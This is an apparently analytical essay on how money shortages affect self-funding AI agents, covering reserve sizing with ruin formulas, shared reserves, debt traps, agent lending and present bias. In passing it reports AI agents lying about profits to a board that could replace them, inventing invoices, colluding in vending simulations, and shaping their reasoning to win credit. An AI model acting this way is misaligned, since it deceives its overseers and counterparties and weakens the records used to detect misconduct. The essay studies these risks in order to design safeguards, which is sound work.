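Firms resemble self-funding agents more closely than people do, because they keep accounts and may have to close when they can't pay. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data from 1957 to 1986 on 35 large passenger airlines. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. This could mean that airlines short of money spend less on safety, but bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

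Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tried harder to separate cause from coincidence by studying shocks to firms' cash flow. Workers' injury rates rose when firms lost cash and fell when firms gained it. Firms with more debt also had more injuries. Higher injury rates were associated with substantially lower firm value, which suggests that firms cut safety because they were short of money rather than because cutting it was a good investment.

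This helps explain why extra cash improved safety in firms but did not reduce crime among lottery winners. A firm that wants safer machines may be unable to afford them, but a person doesn't need money to refrain from stealing. The same distinction applies to corner-cutting by AI agents. More money could pay for checks that an agent would otherwise skip, but an agent doesn't need a bigger budget to avoid sending a false invoice.

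The result also fits Gilje's finding that oil and gas companies took less risk as they approached distress. Drilling exploratory wells and maintaining safe workplaces both cost money, and a firm under pressure may cut both. An agent short of funds might also become more cautious about new ventures and more careless about checking its work. Measuring only how many risky ventures it took on would then overstate its safety.

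Money can affect honesty even among professionals who are not poor. *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* (Dimmock, Gerken and Van Alfen, 2021) compared changes in home values among American financial advisers who worked at the same firm and lived in the same postal area. Advisers committed more misconduct when their homes did worse. The link also held for customers in other states, which suggests that it did not arise just because customers who had lost money on their own homes complained more. It was stronger for advisers whose careers were at less risk if they were caught.

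These advisers could buy food, but a person with a good salary can still be short of money for a mortgage and other commitments. A better distinction than need may be between money that someone has already committed and money that is free. Slack is only the free money, while a large balance can include both. People who lose a benefit or much of their pay still owe the rent they agreed to when they had the money. Lottery winners mostly gain money on top of commitments they could already meet. The Chicago families who signed new leases turned a one-time payment into a new monthly bill. This explanation came after the results, however, and none of these studies was designed to test it.

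An unexpected budget cut might harm an AI agent more than a budget that was small from the start. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups of agents the same total funds, but letting one group take on monthly costs before its income falls.

### Hunger, stress and the fear of prison

The fall in violence in Chicago is the finding least likely to apply to AI agents. Palmer and colleagues think stable housing kept people out of situations where fights break out, and software doesn't need housing. The SSI result also depends on bodily need. People need food regardless of the benefit's rules, but an AI agent has a comparable need only if it acts as though shutdown matters. Some models in the survival experiments did, while others hardly responded to the prospect of shutdown.

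People and agents also face different punishments. People who steal or give dishonest advice risk prison or the loss of a career. An agent can lose its balance, its permissions or its chance to keep running, but it can't go to prison. The effect was stronger among advisers with less at stake, which is a reason to expect more trouble from an agent with little to lose when its money runs short. Studies of cheating games are more comparable to the agent's situation, because their participants also had no legal punishment to fear.

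Any lasting effects on agents would also need a different cause. Young people who lost SSI may have stayed in crime because their criminal records kept them out of work. A new copy of an agent has no such record, but an agent that keeps notes on which methods earned money could go on using a dishonest one after its balance recovers. An operator who adds funds late should therefore also inspect the agent's saved memory.

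Reminders seem to work differently in at least some models than in people. The Thai farmers ignored a reminder of the norm when they were poor, but in DECIDE-SIM, added sentences about guilt sharply reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's misconduct at the lowest level of power. The messages differed, and the DECIDE-SIM result comes from one model, but operators need not assume that moral instructions fail when an agent is short of money. The Kenyan finding about financial questions is easier to apply. It suggests that frequent messages about runway could be harmless when an agent has plenty of money and harmful when it has little. An experiment could check this by varying the balance and the messages separately.

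The findings about workplace safety depend least on hunger or fear. An agent can save money by skipping checks, much as a firm can by putting off repairs. The agent could recover faster, though, because it can resume checks in the next cycle without buying equipment or training staff.

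## How large a reserve needs to be

Fairly simple mathematics shows how well a reserve protects an agent from running out of money, though it is uncertain whether a reserve also makes the agent more honest. Insurers have the same problem because they collect steady premiums and pay unpredictable claims. Actuaries have worked on it since the early twentieth century, and their methods give the probability that an agent whose income varies from day to day will run out of money, known as the ruin probability.

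### Deriving the formula

Columbia University's *Gambler’s Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes, describes an insurer that earns $1 a day but on some days also pays a $2 claim, so it ends each day either $1 richer or $1 poorer. If it gains on 60% of days and loses on 40%, it has a two-in-three chance of eventual ruin when it starts with a reserve of $1. If it starts with $2, it is ruined only if its reserve falls to $1 and later to zero. Each fall has a two-in-three chance, so the risk of ruin is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. Every further dollar of reserve multiplies the risk by 2/3.

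An agent's income comes in less tidy amounts, but similar reasoning applies. To lose $200, the agent has to lose $100 and then another $100. Its ruin probability must therefore shrink by the same factor with each dollar of reserve, which gives it the form $e^{-wu}$. Here $u$ is the reserve and $w$ measures how much protection each dollar provides. To find $w$, let $X$ be the agent's gain or loss on one day. The risk today has to equal the average of the risks that the agent might face tomorrow:

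$$e^{-wu} = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-w(u+X)}\right], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-wX}\right] = 1$$

Let $m$ be the mean daily gain after costs, and $s$ the standard deviation of daily income, which is the typical size of its swings around the average. If daily results follow a bell curve, the average in the second equation works out as $e^{-wm + w^2s^2/2}$. This equals 1 when $w = 2m/s^2$, so

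$$P(\text{ruin}) = e^{-2mu/s^2}$$

*A Note on the Ruin Problem with Risky Investments* calls this a "back of the envelope" calculation. It assumes that the mean and standard deviation never change, and that a bad day doesn't make the next day more likely to be bad. It also assumes that the balance moves in small steps, so it doesn't jump far past zero, and that the agent keeps all its profits and stops as soon as its balance reaches zero.

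An operator who checks the balance only once a day will miss some brief dips, so the true risk is slightly lower. Jasnovidov (2020), in *Approximation of ruin probability and ruin time in discrete Brownian risk models*, shows that for large reserves, daily checks multiply the risk by a constant, which is about 0.9 in the example below.

### A reserve of $460

Suppose an agent gains $2 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $20. Each dollar of reserve then cuts the ruin probability by about 1%. The table also shows an agent with the same average gain but a standard deviation of $40.

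| Reserve | Ruin probability if $s$ = $20 | Ruin probability if $s$ = $40 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 37% | 78% |
| $200 | 13.5% | 61% |
| $460 | 1% | 32% |
| $1,840 | Under 0.001% | 1% |

Doubling the swings quadruples the reserve needed to keep the risk at 1%, because the formula squares $s$. An agent could therefore hold a much smaller reserve by steadying its income, for example by selling subscriptions instead of one-off jobs.

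Bad days may also cluster, since a lost customer or a broken tool can hurt for weeks. Say the correlation is 0.5 between one day and the next, 0.25 between days two apart, and so on. Each day is linked to the days before it and the days after it, so over a long period the variance of total income grows by a factor of

$$1 + 2\,(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots) = 3$$

The reserve for a 1% risk also roughly triples, to about $1,380. Cossette, Marceau and Maume-Deschamps (2009) confirm in *Adjustment coefficient for risk processes in some dependent contexts* that, under fairly general conditions, the ruin probability still falls exponentially when results are linked over time, but at a different rate.

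Rare large losses cause a different error. The formula treats the balance as falling gradually to zero, so it ignores what *On approximations for the distribution of the time of first level crossing* (2018) calls overshoot, where one loss takes the balance well below zero. Suppose an agent gains $4 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $196 on the other, perhaps because a customer demands a refund. Its mean is still $2 and its standard deviation is still about $20. But with a reserve of $460, its true ruin probability is about 3.5%, and it needs about $660 to reduce that to 1%.

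A grace period lowers the agent's risk. Jasnovidov finds that it too multiplies the risk by a constant. If the agent in the main example shuts down only after ten days in a row below zero, and can keep trading during that time, its risk falls by about half. Adding $80 to the reserve would have the same effect.

Withdrawals can undo all of this. If the owner takes out everything above $460, a long enough run of bad days will eventually empty the balance. In the example, this takes more than a decade on average. If the owner takes out everything above $100, it takes only a month or two.

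### When a reserve only buys time

If an agent's mean gain is zero or negative, it will eventually run out of money, however large its reserve. An agent that loses $2 a day on average will last about 230 days with $460 and about 460 days with $920. One that exactly breaks even has an even chance of running out within about three years if it starts with $460, and within two months if it starts with $100. Many real agents have done worse than break even. A larger reserve would only have delayed running out for the build or die agent that earned less than a twentieth of its costs.

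In Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation that Li and colleagues studied, an agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, so it can cover 250 days of fees without buying or selling anything. After ten unpaid days, on day 260, the simulation would remove it, with 105 days of the year left. To last the full year without doing any business, it would need $712, which would cover 356 days of fees and leave the last nine days unpaid.

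The fee matters little to successful agents in these simulations. Claude Opus 5 finished a recent contest between vending machines with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If it also started with $500, it gained about $29 a day. At that rate, a $500 reserve has a ruin probability of 1% or less under the formula, as long as daily swings stay below about $80.

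A trading agent can also run out of money much sooner than an idle one, because it pays for stock before customers' money arrives. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run simulated online shops for a year, five times each, starting with ¥100,000. Revenue stayed in escrow for nine days after an order shipped, and the agent then had to withdraw it from a platform wallet. In one typical case, the agent paid ¥2,447 for stock and received its first cash from that stock on day 16. A run ended after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance.

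Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two of them, both by GPT-5.5, ended on day 17, before any revenue had reached the agent. Those agents must have spent all their starting money and overdrawn their accounts by about day 8. The ruin formula would not have shown this risk, because it doesn't include a delay between a sale and the payment. An agent that spends $10 a day on stock and waits 16 days for the first cash needs $160 to cover the stock, on top of any reserve against bad luck.

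Some of the agents spent a combined 177 days overdrawn. On 66 of those days, the platform wallet already held enough to cover the shortfall, so an automatic transfer would have covered it without any extra money.

### Sharing one reserve

Several agents can protect themselves more cheaply by sharing a reserve. If $n$ agents have independent incomes with the same mean and standard deviation, the group gains $nm$ a day on average, and the variance of its income is $ns^2$. The group's ruin probability is

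$$e^{-2(nm)u/(ns^2)} = e^{-2mu/s^2}$$

The number of agents cancels out, so a shared reserve of $460 gives the whole group the same 1% risk that it would give one agent. Ten agents with separate reserves would need $4,600 in total, and there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one failed. If the shared reserve runs out, however, all ten agents stop together.

This saving depends on the agents having bad days at different times. If they all use the same model provider, a price rise or an outage hits them all at once. If any two agents' incomes on the same day have a correlation of $r$, the required reserve is multiplied by $1 + (n-1)r$. For ten agents, it rises from $460 to about $875 at a correlation of 0.1 and to about $2,530 at 0.5, and at a correlation of 1 the pool saves nothing.

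In *AgentBank*, Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a more detailed model. They designed a bank for AI agents, run by code on a blockchain, that holds one reserve behind many accounts. They simulated how much money would cover the agents' payments on 99% of days. When agents' needs were independent, 1,000 agents sharing a reserve needed 22% of what they would have needed with separate reserves. This rose to 40% when the correlation between their needs was only 0.05, to 64% at 0.2 and to 88% at 0.5. The simulation used synthetic payments because most recorded payments between real agents are fake or internal to one operator.

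Agents that share a pool may also spend what others have saved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team of agents with a fixed pool of API credits that resets every day. Each agent does its own task better by using the credits freely, so none has a reason to conserve them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an experiment in which four copies of a model could store electricity privately, add to a shared reserve or draw on it. Each copy's goal was to keep its own supply running, and it had no instruction to protect the reserve. The study treats the resulting overuse as self-defeating because draining the reserve left less for everyone later, including the agents that drained it.

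Fear that others will withdraw can empty a pool even faster. In one of Xiang and colleagues' simulations, automated depositors claimed the entire reserve within 27 seconds of learning that the bank had lost money, whereas human owners took 2.6 hours. No person could step in that quickly, so the rules for handling a run have to be set in advance. Suppose the bank loses 5% of its assets and pays withdrawals in full, in order of arrival. If half the deposits leave first, the remaining depositors recover 90% of their money, and if nine-tenths leave, they recover only half. If the bank instead reduces every withdrawal by 5% as soon as it recognises the loss, everyone recovers 95% and nobody gains by withdrawing first.

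Operators can reduce these dangers by capping what each agent may draw and by making contributions binding. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven models in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding. Groups remained stable when enough agents committed money early, before defensive behaviour became self-reinforcing. Operators could also have agents share only part of their reserves. Qu and colleagues describe a design in which each copy of an agent keeps a private wallet and pays part of any surplus above a threshold into a second wallet that it shares with its developer. They present this as a way for the developer to profit, but the second wallet could serve as a common reserve for the copies.

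### Time spent near the cutoff

An agent with a low ruin probability can still come close to ruin. If an agent cuts corners whenever it has less than $100, the chance that its balance ever falls that low matters more than the chance that it reaches zero. The same formula gives this chance if only the money above $100 counts as the reserve. The agent with $460 has a 2.7% chance of ever falling to $100. It would need $560 to reduce that chance to 1%.

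How long it stays there matters too, since each day near the cutoff brings new opportunities to cheat. For an agent that starts with a reserve $u$ of at least $L$, the average number of days it spends with less than $L$ before it either fails or leaves the danger zone for good is

$$\frac{e^{-wu}}{m}\left(\frac{e^{wL}-1}{w} - L\right), \qquad w = \frac{2m}{s^2}$$

Two agents with the same ruin probability can spend very different amounts of time short of money. Suppose each starts with $200. One gains an average of $2 a day with a standard deviation of $20, and the other gains an average of 2 cents a day with a standard deviation of $2. Both have a ruin probability of 13.5%, because $2m/s^2$ is 0.01 for each, where $m$ is the average daily gain and $s$ is its standard deviation. But the first spends about five days below $100 on average, and the second about 486, because its balance changes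 so slowly that it takes much longer to recover. An operator who compared only ruin probabilities would miss this difference in how long each agent has a reason to cut corners.

Even a fast-moving agent usually runs out of money gradually. Jasnovidov's results imply that if the agent with $460 runs out, it will typically take about 230 days, because agents that run out lose money about as fast as an average agent gains it. This gives the operator time to notice the decline, but the agent spends those months under growing pressure.

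We don't know how much a low balance itself changes an agent's conduct. MemeEconomy found no sign of an effect, but Li and colleagues found that the odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days over the simulated year. The agents may have behaved better because their balances grew, or they may have been testing their rivals early on and then settled into a routine.

### Months of costs

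A common rule of thumb for households and small firms is to hold a few months' costs, often three. The next table applies this rule to five hypothetical agents that each cost $5 a day to run, so three months' costs are about $450 for each.

| Mean daily gain | Standard deviation | Reserve for a 1% ruin probability | Three months' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $5 | $29 | $450 |
| $2 | $20 | $460 | $450 |
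| $2 | $40 | $1,840 | $450 |
| $0.50 | $20 | $1,840 | $450 |
| −$2 | $20 | No reserve is enough | $450 |

The rule happens to suit the second agent. It gives the first about 15 times what the formula requires and the third and fourth about a quarter. Costs tell an operator how long an agent could survive with no income at all, but not how likely that is. Rearranging the formula shows what matters for a 1% risk:

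$$u = \frac{s^2 \ln 100}{2m} \approx 2.3\,\frac{s^2}{m}$$

An agent with a thin margin needs a larger reserve than a more profitable one with the same swings, even if their costs are identical.

Holding too much is also wasteful. In E-Commerce Bench, three models kept at least ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh out of 18. The two models that earned the most held the smallest average buffers of the 14 that never went bankrupt. The buffers were not assigned, so better traders may simply have found more uses for their cash. A reserve may also affect how hard an agent works.

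A simple rule can work as well as a more elaborate one. Xiang and colleagues replayed a crisis of April 2026, when a lending market that held the bank's invested money froze for four days. They compared reserves set at a fixed percentage of deposits with reserves recalculated from the previous two weeks of payments. For the same loss of investment income, the recalculated reserves prevented no more failed payments than the fixed ones, because the freeze could not be predicted from past payments. A fixed reserve of 5% was enough in normal times, but avoiding failures during the freeze took 15% when customers withdrew a tenth of their deposits and 30% when they withdrew a quarter.

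The ruin formula has a similar weakness, because an operator has to estimate $m$ and $s$ from past results. A month of records gives a fair estimate of the standard deviation but a poor one of the mean. With daily swings of $20, the average over 30 days is typically off by almost $4, which is more than the $2 gain. Cutting that error to $1 would take about 400 days, and even then an observed gain of $2 would barely rule out that the agent only breaks even. For a new agent, sizing the reserve in months of costs is therefore a better starting point, since the operator at least knows what the agent spends.

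## Borrowing and debt traps

An agent with no reserve can sometimes borrow to get through a bad week, but it then pays interest with money it could have saved for the next one. In a debt trap, repayments leave the borrower so short of money that it has to borrow again.

### A sound business with a growing debt

Suppose an agent earns $12 a day and costs $10 a day to run. It borrows $50 at 5% interest a day and puts its whole $2 daily surplus toward the debt. The first day's interest is $2.50, so the agent owes $50.50 after its payment. The next day's interest is slightly higher, so the debt grows faster each day. The table compares this debt with two smaller loans on the same terms.

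| Day | Borrowed $30 | Borrowed $40 | Borrowed $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $40.00 | $50.00 |
| 10 | $23.71 | $40.00 | $56.29 |
| 30 | Repaid | $40.00 | $83.22 |
| 60 | Repaid | $40.00 | $226.79 |

All three agents run the same profitable business. The first clears its debt on day 29, the second pays $2 a day forever, and the third can never catch up. With a daily surplus $m$ and a daily interest rate $r$, a debt grows if it is larger than $m/r$, which here is $40. After $t$ days, a debt that started at $D_0$ has become

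$$D_t = 40 + (D_0 - 40)\times 1.05^t$$

A gift of just over $10 on the first day would free the agent that borrowed $50 from its debt trap, but the gift would have to be more than $43 by day 30 and almost $187 by day 60.

The loan turns an average gain of $2 a day into a loss of 50 cents, so a reserve can only delay the point at which the agent runs out of money. The agent also can't easily tell whether its average surplus covers the interest, because a few weeks of records are a poor guide to that average. Its true surplus might be zero, in which case any debt would grow.

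### Players who did better without credit

People who are short of something seem to borrow more than is good for them. In a quiz game that Shah and colleagues used in 2012 and 2019, players guessed popular answers to survey questions. "Poor" players had 15 seconds a round and "rich" players had 50. When a round ran out, some players could borrow time, either without interest or by giving up two seconds for each second borrowed. Among the 1,439 players analysed in the 2019 version, the poor borrowed 29% of their total time and the rich 8%.

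The table shows the 2019 scores, which the researchers calculated separately for poor and rich players. A score of 0 is roughly the average for a player's own group, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Players | No borrowing | Borrowing without interest | Borrowing with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.48 | −0.02 | −0.41 |
| Rich | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

Players short of time scored highest when they couldn't borrow seconds from later questions. Even interest-free borrowing lowered their scores by half a standard deviation, perhaps because the easiest answers come to mind first, so extra seconds on one question earn fewer points than the first seconds on the next.

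Another version came closer to a debt trap, because borrowing shortened the later rounds. Each round, poor players' time shrank by about 9% of its original length, compared with 2% for rich players. As their time shrank, poor players borrowed a slightly larger share of what they had left.

The borrowing results replicated well, but the evidence for the original explanation was weaker. In 2012, poor players who took longer to aim in the slingshot game also borrowed more, which suggested that they neglected the future because they were focused on the present. That correlation did not appear in 2019. A simpler explanation is that a small allowance runs out more often, which would also be true for an AI agent, whatever it focuses on.

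These games probably understate the benefits of credit, because players could only move time from one round to another. They had no emergency to survive and nothing to invest in.

### Paying off the moneylender

In *Debt Traps?* (2019), Karlan, Mullainathan and Roth tested whether a single payment could free people from expensive debt. They ran three experiments with 1,951 market vendors who had borrowed regularly from moneylenders for five years. Vendors in Chennai, India, paid an average of 4.7% interest a day, close to the rate in the $50 example, while those in Cagayan de Oro, in the Philippines, paid 13% a month. The researchers paid off the debts of randomly chosen vendors, which averaged $17 in Chennai and $44 and $70 in the two Philippine experiments.

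Most of these vendors were back in debt within six weeks. The table shows the effect of the debt payoff on the share of vendors with moneylender debt, in percentage points relative to vendors who got no help.

| Experiment | First survey | Last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Chennai, 2007 | −17 (after 2–4 months) | +3 (after 9–10 months) |
| Cagayan de Oro, 2007 | −37 (after 1 month) | +11 (after 18 months) |
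| Cagayan de Oro, 2010 | −9 (after 1 month) | −4 (after 18–19 months) |

None of the differences at the last survey was statistically significant. The 2007 Philippine result is the least certain because the last survey there counted only vendors' business loans and may have missed a lasting effect on their other debts. Brief training on the cost of borrowing did little by itself. Combined with the debt payoff, it may have temporarily slowed the return to debt in the Philippines in 2007.

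The Chennai vendors' situation was somewhat different from that of the agent with the $50 loan. Vendors who got no help owed about $25 on average, on which interest at 4.7% a day came to roughly $1.17, and they took home $2.87 on a typical day. They could in principle have repaid a little at a time, though their families also had to live on that money. Karlan and colleagues consider several reasons why they didn't, including present bias, sudden losses of income and the lack of a safe place to save, but can't tell from their data which mattered most.

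Paying off the vendors' debts also left them without a reserve. An agent in that position would soon have to borrow again. If its income averages $2 a day above its costs and swings by $20, it has a 61% chance of running out of money at some point, even with no debt and $50 in hand. A one-off grant therefore needs to cover both the debt and a reserve. Even that may not be enough, since the agent can spend the reserve. Karlan and colleagues cite research in which lottery winners who received $50,000 to $150,000 went bankrupt as often as those who won much less.

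But a grant can do good without ending debt. In the 2010 experiment, a year and a half after the researchers paid off some vendors' debts, those vendors were earning about $1.15 (17%) more a day than the others and had about $82 more in working capital. They seem to have put the money into their businesses and gone on borrowing. An owner who gave AI agents a similar grant and looked only at their debts would call it a failure even if it had raised their earnings.

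### Debt and honesty

A lender who learns that a borrower is failing may refuse to renew the loan, so a borrower in trouble has a reason to hide it. Some of the models that Lu and colleagues tested similarly reported false profits to a board that might replace them. But it is unclear whether AI agents lie to lenders. Lei and colleagues put sellers under debt pressure, but the debt was fictional and the sellers were dealing with customers rather than lenders.

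*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* studied what lenders do, so it isn't the missing test. The borrower could not lie, because the program certified everything the borrower disclosed. The study shows how quickly nervous lenders can ruin a borrower who could have repaid them.

In its debt experiment, eight agents had each lent the same borrower $1 (the dollar here stands for the experiment's unit of money). The borrower had 20 cents in cash and $9.50 in assets that would pay out between rounds 4 and 7. Two loans came due in round 1, two more in round 3, and so on. A lender whose loan was due could demand repayment or wait another round. If enough lenders waited, the borrower could pay everyone, and a lender who stayed to the end received $1.15. Otherwise the borrower had to sell assets early at 70 cents on the dollar.

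The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 runs, in 26 of them before its first assets paid out. The study's figures show why. If the first two lenders both demand repayment, the borrower owes them $2.04 and has to sell about $2.63 of assets to repay them. That leaves $6.87 of assets against the $6.89 it will owe the other six, which counts as a default. The two who demanded repayment receive $1.02 each, and the six who waited get about 80 cents each. Each lender therefore has a good reason to leave first, even though the resulting default is bad for nearly everyone.

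The researchers also varied the borrower's starting cash with four of the seven models, which makes this a rare test of a reserve. They scored the outcome from 0 (worst for the whole group) to 1 (best). The average score was 0.06 with no cash, 0.21 with 20 cents and 0.15 with 50 cents. The 50-cent reserve would have covered the first two withdrawals, but not two more in round 3.

Standstill agreements among the lenders worked much better. Lenders promised not to demand repayment, though they could leave after giving a round's notice. When these agreements were available, defaults across all seven models fell from 83% to 37% of runs. Even when the borrower started with no cash, it repaid everyone in 16 of 20 runs. Lenders who signed also saw how much money others had committed, so the promise itself may not explain the whole improvement. The agreements did little for some models. Groups of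 DeepSeek agents still made the borrower default every time, and groups of the two GPT-5.6 models did so in eight runs out of ten.

For a self-funding agent, several short loans may be more dangerous than one longer loan of the same total size. Short loans also give the agent more reason to lie, because admitting to one bad week could set off withdrawals that ruin it. Lenders could rely less on the agent's word if they could see records it cannot edit, such as its balance on a payment platform.

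### Loans that agents can already get

Some payment services let agents spend only within limits that a person has set. Amazon's *Agents that transact*, for example, describes a system that checks an agent's spending against a budget for each session. But agents can already borrow elsewhere, mostly in small amounts.

Clawloan's *Agent Documentation* describes loans that require no collateral or human approval. A new agent can borrow $10 to $50 for up to seven days, and after five successful repayments the limit rises to between $100 and $500. Interest is only 2 to 8% a year, so borrowing $50 for a week costs at most about 8 cents. Repaying the $50 on time is harder. An agent with a surplus of $2 a day can save only $14 in a week, so it can't repay the loan unless the borrowed money quickly brings in more. An agent that repays late may face a 5% penalty. The suggested uses include ordinary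 running costs such as model calls, transaction fees and web hosting.

The company t54 offers an invitation-only credit line, ClawCredit, that pays for online services on an agent's behalf. A person, rather than the agent, is supposed to repay the debt later. This is close to a soft budget constraint, in which the budget holder expects someone else to cover any overspending. The credit limit depends partly on the agent's code, prompts and recorded reasoning, and t54 warns that fabricated material will lead to a low limit or a refusal. An agent that knows this has an incentive to write reasoning that will impress the lender, which would make the records less useful for detecting misconduct.

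Other lenders are appearing. Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026) lists a tool launched in February that lets agents borrow through the cryptocurrency lending system Aave. FF News reports that Bank of Bots made a loan based partly on an agent's transaction history. The agent applied, signed and received the money without a human involved, although its operator had to pass an identity check. The payments company Natural planned to add credit lines in the last quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Natural Raises $30 Million to Build Payment Rails for AI Agents*. In August it secured up to $100 million in financing to support its payments and credit products (Wilson, 2026, *Natural Secures $100MM Credit Facility from Upper90 Capital Management*).

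### Rules for borrowing

An agent should not borrow to pay its ordinary running costs, because a loan spent on last week's server bill buys nothing that will help repay it. It should borrow only when it expects the spending to raise its surplus by more than the loan costs.

Without that exception, the rule would block some very good investments. Suppose the $50 in the example buys a tool that raises the agent's surplus from $2 a day to $5. Even at 5% interest a day, the agent repays the loan on day 15. Saving for the tool instead would take 25 days, and by then the agent would be about $54 worse off than if it had borrowed.

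Even with the exception, the rule will shut down some sound agents that are only waiting for customers to pay. Karlan and colleagues warn against cutting off expensive credit for a similar reason. They cite a South African study in which loans at about 200% annual interest helped people absorb shocks and made them more likely to have a job a year later. An owner could let an agent borrow against money customers already owe it, but the agent would gain by inventing invoices, as CodeProbe's agent did. Lending only against payments a platform already holds for the agent would be safer.

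An agent that borrows can repay a fixed share of its revenue instead of a fixed sum. At 15%, the agent that earns $12 a day pays $1.80, and nothing on a day with no sales. The share has to stay below one-sixth, because a larger one would take more than the $2 surplus and leave the agent unable to cover its costs. The lender also has to set a fixed charge in advance, because interest of 5% a day on $50 would be $2.50, more than the $1.80 payment.

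This arrangement makes lenders wait longer for repayment when business is bad, so they will probably charge more or lend less. It also rewards an agent for hiding income. Clawloan takes 5% of a borrower's profit as a bonus for its lenders, and the agent enters its own profit figure in the sample repayment request. No check on that figure appears in the documentation.

Under a ban on rolling over, an agent can't take out a new loan until it has repaid the old one from its earnings, which limits its debt to one loan and its charges. Clawloan's "flash" loans are an extreme case, because the agent borrows and repays within a single transaction. The ban will sometimes put an agent out of business when it needed only another week to repay. It also turns the repayment date into a cutoff, which gives the agent the same temptation to gamble as any other cutoff. And an agent can get around the ban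 by borrowing from a second lender, unless its owner controls all its borrowing or lenders share their records.

A grace period makes that date less dangerous. If the lender charges no interest on the $50 loan for the first ten days, the agent can pay the debt down to $30, below the $40 line, and clear the rest in another 29 days. The lender gives up about $20 in interest but gets its money back. The lender should also promise not to demand early repayment during the grace period, since such a standstill protected borrowers in the simulation better than extra cash did.

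A ten-day grace period doesn't help an agent whose business loses money, because the agent only loses more in that time. An agent that expects repeated extensions may also borrow carelessly. A lender could limit both problems by allowing one grace period per loan, and only if independent records show that the agent earns more than it costs to run.

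## Present bias and the timing of spending

An agent can run short without borrowing if it spends money at the wrong time, for instance by skipping a cheap check now and paying for an expensive mistake later. One possible reason is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the immediate moment. A present-biased agent makes a sensible plan and then drops it when the time comes. Karlan and colleagues listed present bias among the possible reasons market vendors stayed in debt. An AI agent may put off necessary spending for quite different reasons, which need different remedies.

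### A check that never happens

The usual model of present bias comes from the economist David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, write it as

$$U = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t \geq 1} \delta^{t} u_t$$

In this formula, $u_0$ is the value of what happens now, and $u_t$ is the value of what happens $t$ periods later. The factor $\delta$ is an ordinary discount for each period of waiting. The factor $\beta$ is an extra discount that applies once to everything that isn't immediate. If $\beta$ is 1, there is no present bias.

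Suppose an agent has a $\beta$ of 0.7 and a $\delta$ of 1, and each period is a week. Checking its work costs $10 and prevents an expected loss of $13 the following week, so checking saves $3 on average. Whether the agent pays for the check depends on when it decides.

| When the agent decides | Weight of the check | Weight of the loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the check | $10.00 | 0.7 × $13 = $9.10 | Skip the check |
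| A week ahead | 0.7 × $10 = $7.00 | 0.7 × $13 = $9.10 | Do the check |

Each week this agent plans to check the next week's work, but when that week comes it changes its mind, losing $3 on average. Any $\beta$ below 10/13 (about 0.77) has the same effect.

Ordinary impatience doesn't produce this change of mind. An agent with a $\beta$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of 0.7 also skips the check on the day, when it weighs $10 against 0.7 × $13 = $9.10. But a week ahead it weighs 0.7 × $10 = $7 against 0.49 × $13 = $6.37, so it never planned to do the check.

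The present-biased agent can settle the conflict a week ahead by putting $10 into a fund that pays only for checks. On the day, skipping the check no longer frees $10 for something else, so the agent has no reason to skip it. The agent would accept this because, a week ahead, it wants the check to happen. The fund has to restrict what the money is for, because if it only held the money until a certain date, the agent would face the original choice again then.

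### Payday and locked savings

People who are short of money can look more present-biased than they are. For *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016), Carvalho, Meier and Wang randomly assigned low-income American households to take an online survey before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday behaved as if they were more present-biased when choosing between less money sooner and more money later, but not when choosing when to do extra work. The researchers also found no difference between the groups on cognitive tests, which fits the failed replications of the claim that scarcity reduces cognitive capacity.

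People probably wanted money at once because they had bills to pay before payday. If a lack of money had made them care more about the present in general, it should have affected their choices about work too. An AI agent can also have urgent bills. If it has $12 and must pay $5 for its server tonight, it can't afford a $10 check, whatever its $\beta$.

Some people seem to know that they will be tempted. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered 710 randomly chosen clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that locked their money until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the lock was its main attraction, and 202 clients (28%) opened one. Women whose earlier survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to do so. After a year, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among the clients offered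 the account, including those who declined it, than in a control group.

An AI agent's owner can impose a lock that the agent hasn't asked for. But the bank's clients chose their own goals, and most people refused the account, so we can't tell from the study how well a lock works on someone who doesn't want it.

### Whether language models are present-biased

Erdem and Ashok asked seven models how much money in one year, and how much in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. If the answers are $X$ and $Y$, then

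$$100 = \beta\delta X \quad\text{and}\quad 100 = \beta\delta^{10}Y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta = \left(\frac{X}{Y}\right)^{1/9} \quad\text{and}\quad \beta = \frac{100}{\delta X}$$

The models' median answers were $105 and $259, which give a $\delta$ of 0.90 and a $\beta$ of 1.05. The researchers also had answers from people in 53 countries, and the medians for the countries and models together were $200 and $1,000, which give a $\delta$ of 0.84 and a $\beta$ of 0.60. On this measure, the models don't share people's strong present bias.

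The measure is crude because the shortest delay is a year, while an agent's decisions about checks concern days or weeks. The results also appear to contain a mistake. Erdem and Ashok report a $\delta$ above 1 for several models, which would require a model to ask for less money after ten years than after one, but in their table every model's median answer is higher for ten years.

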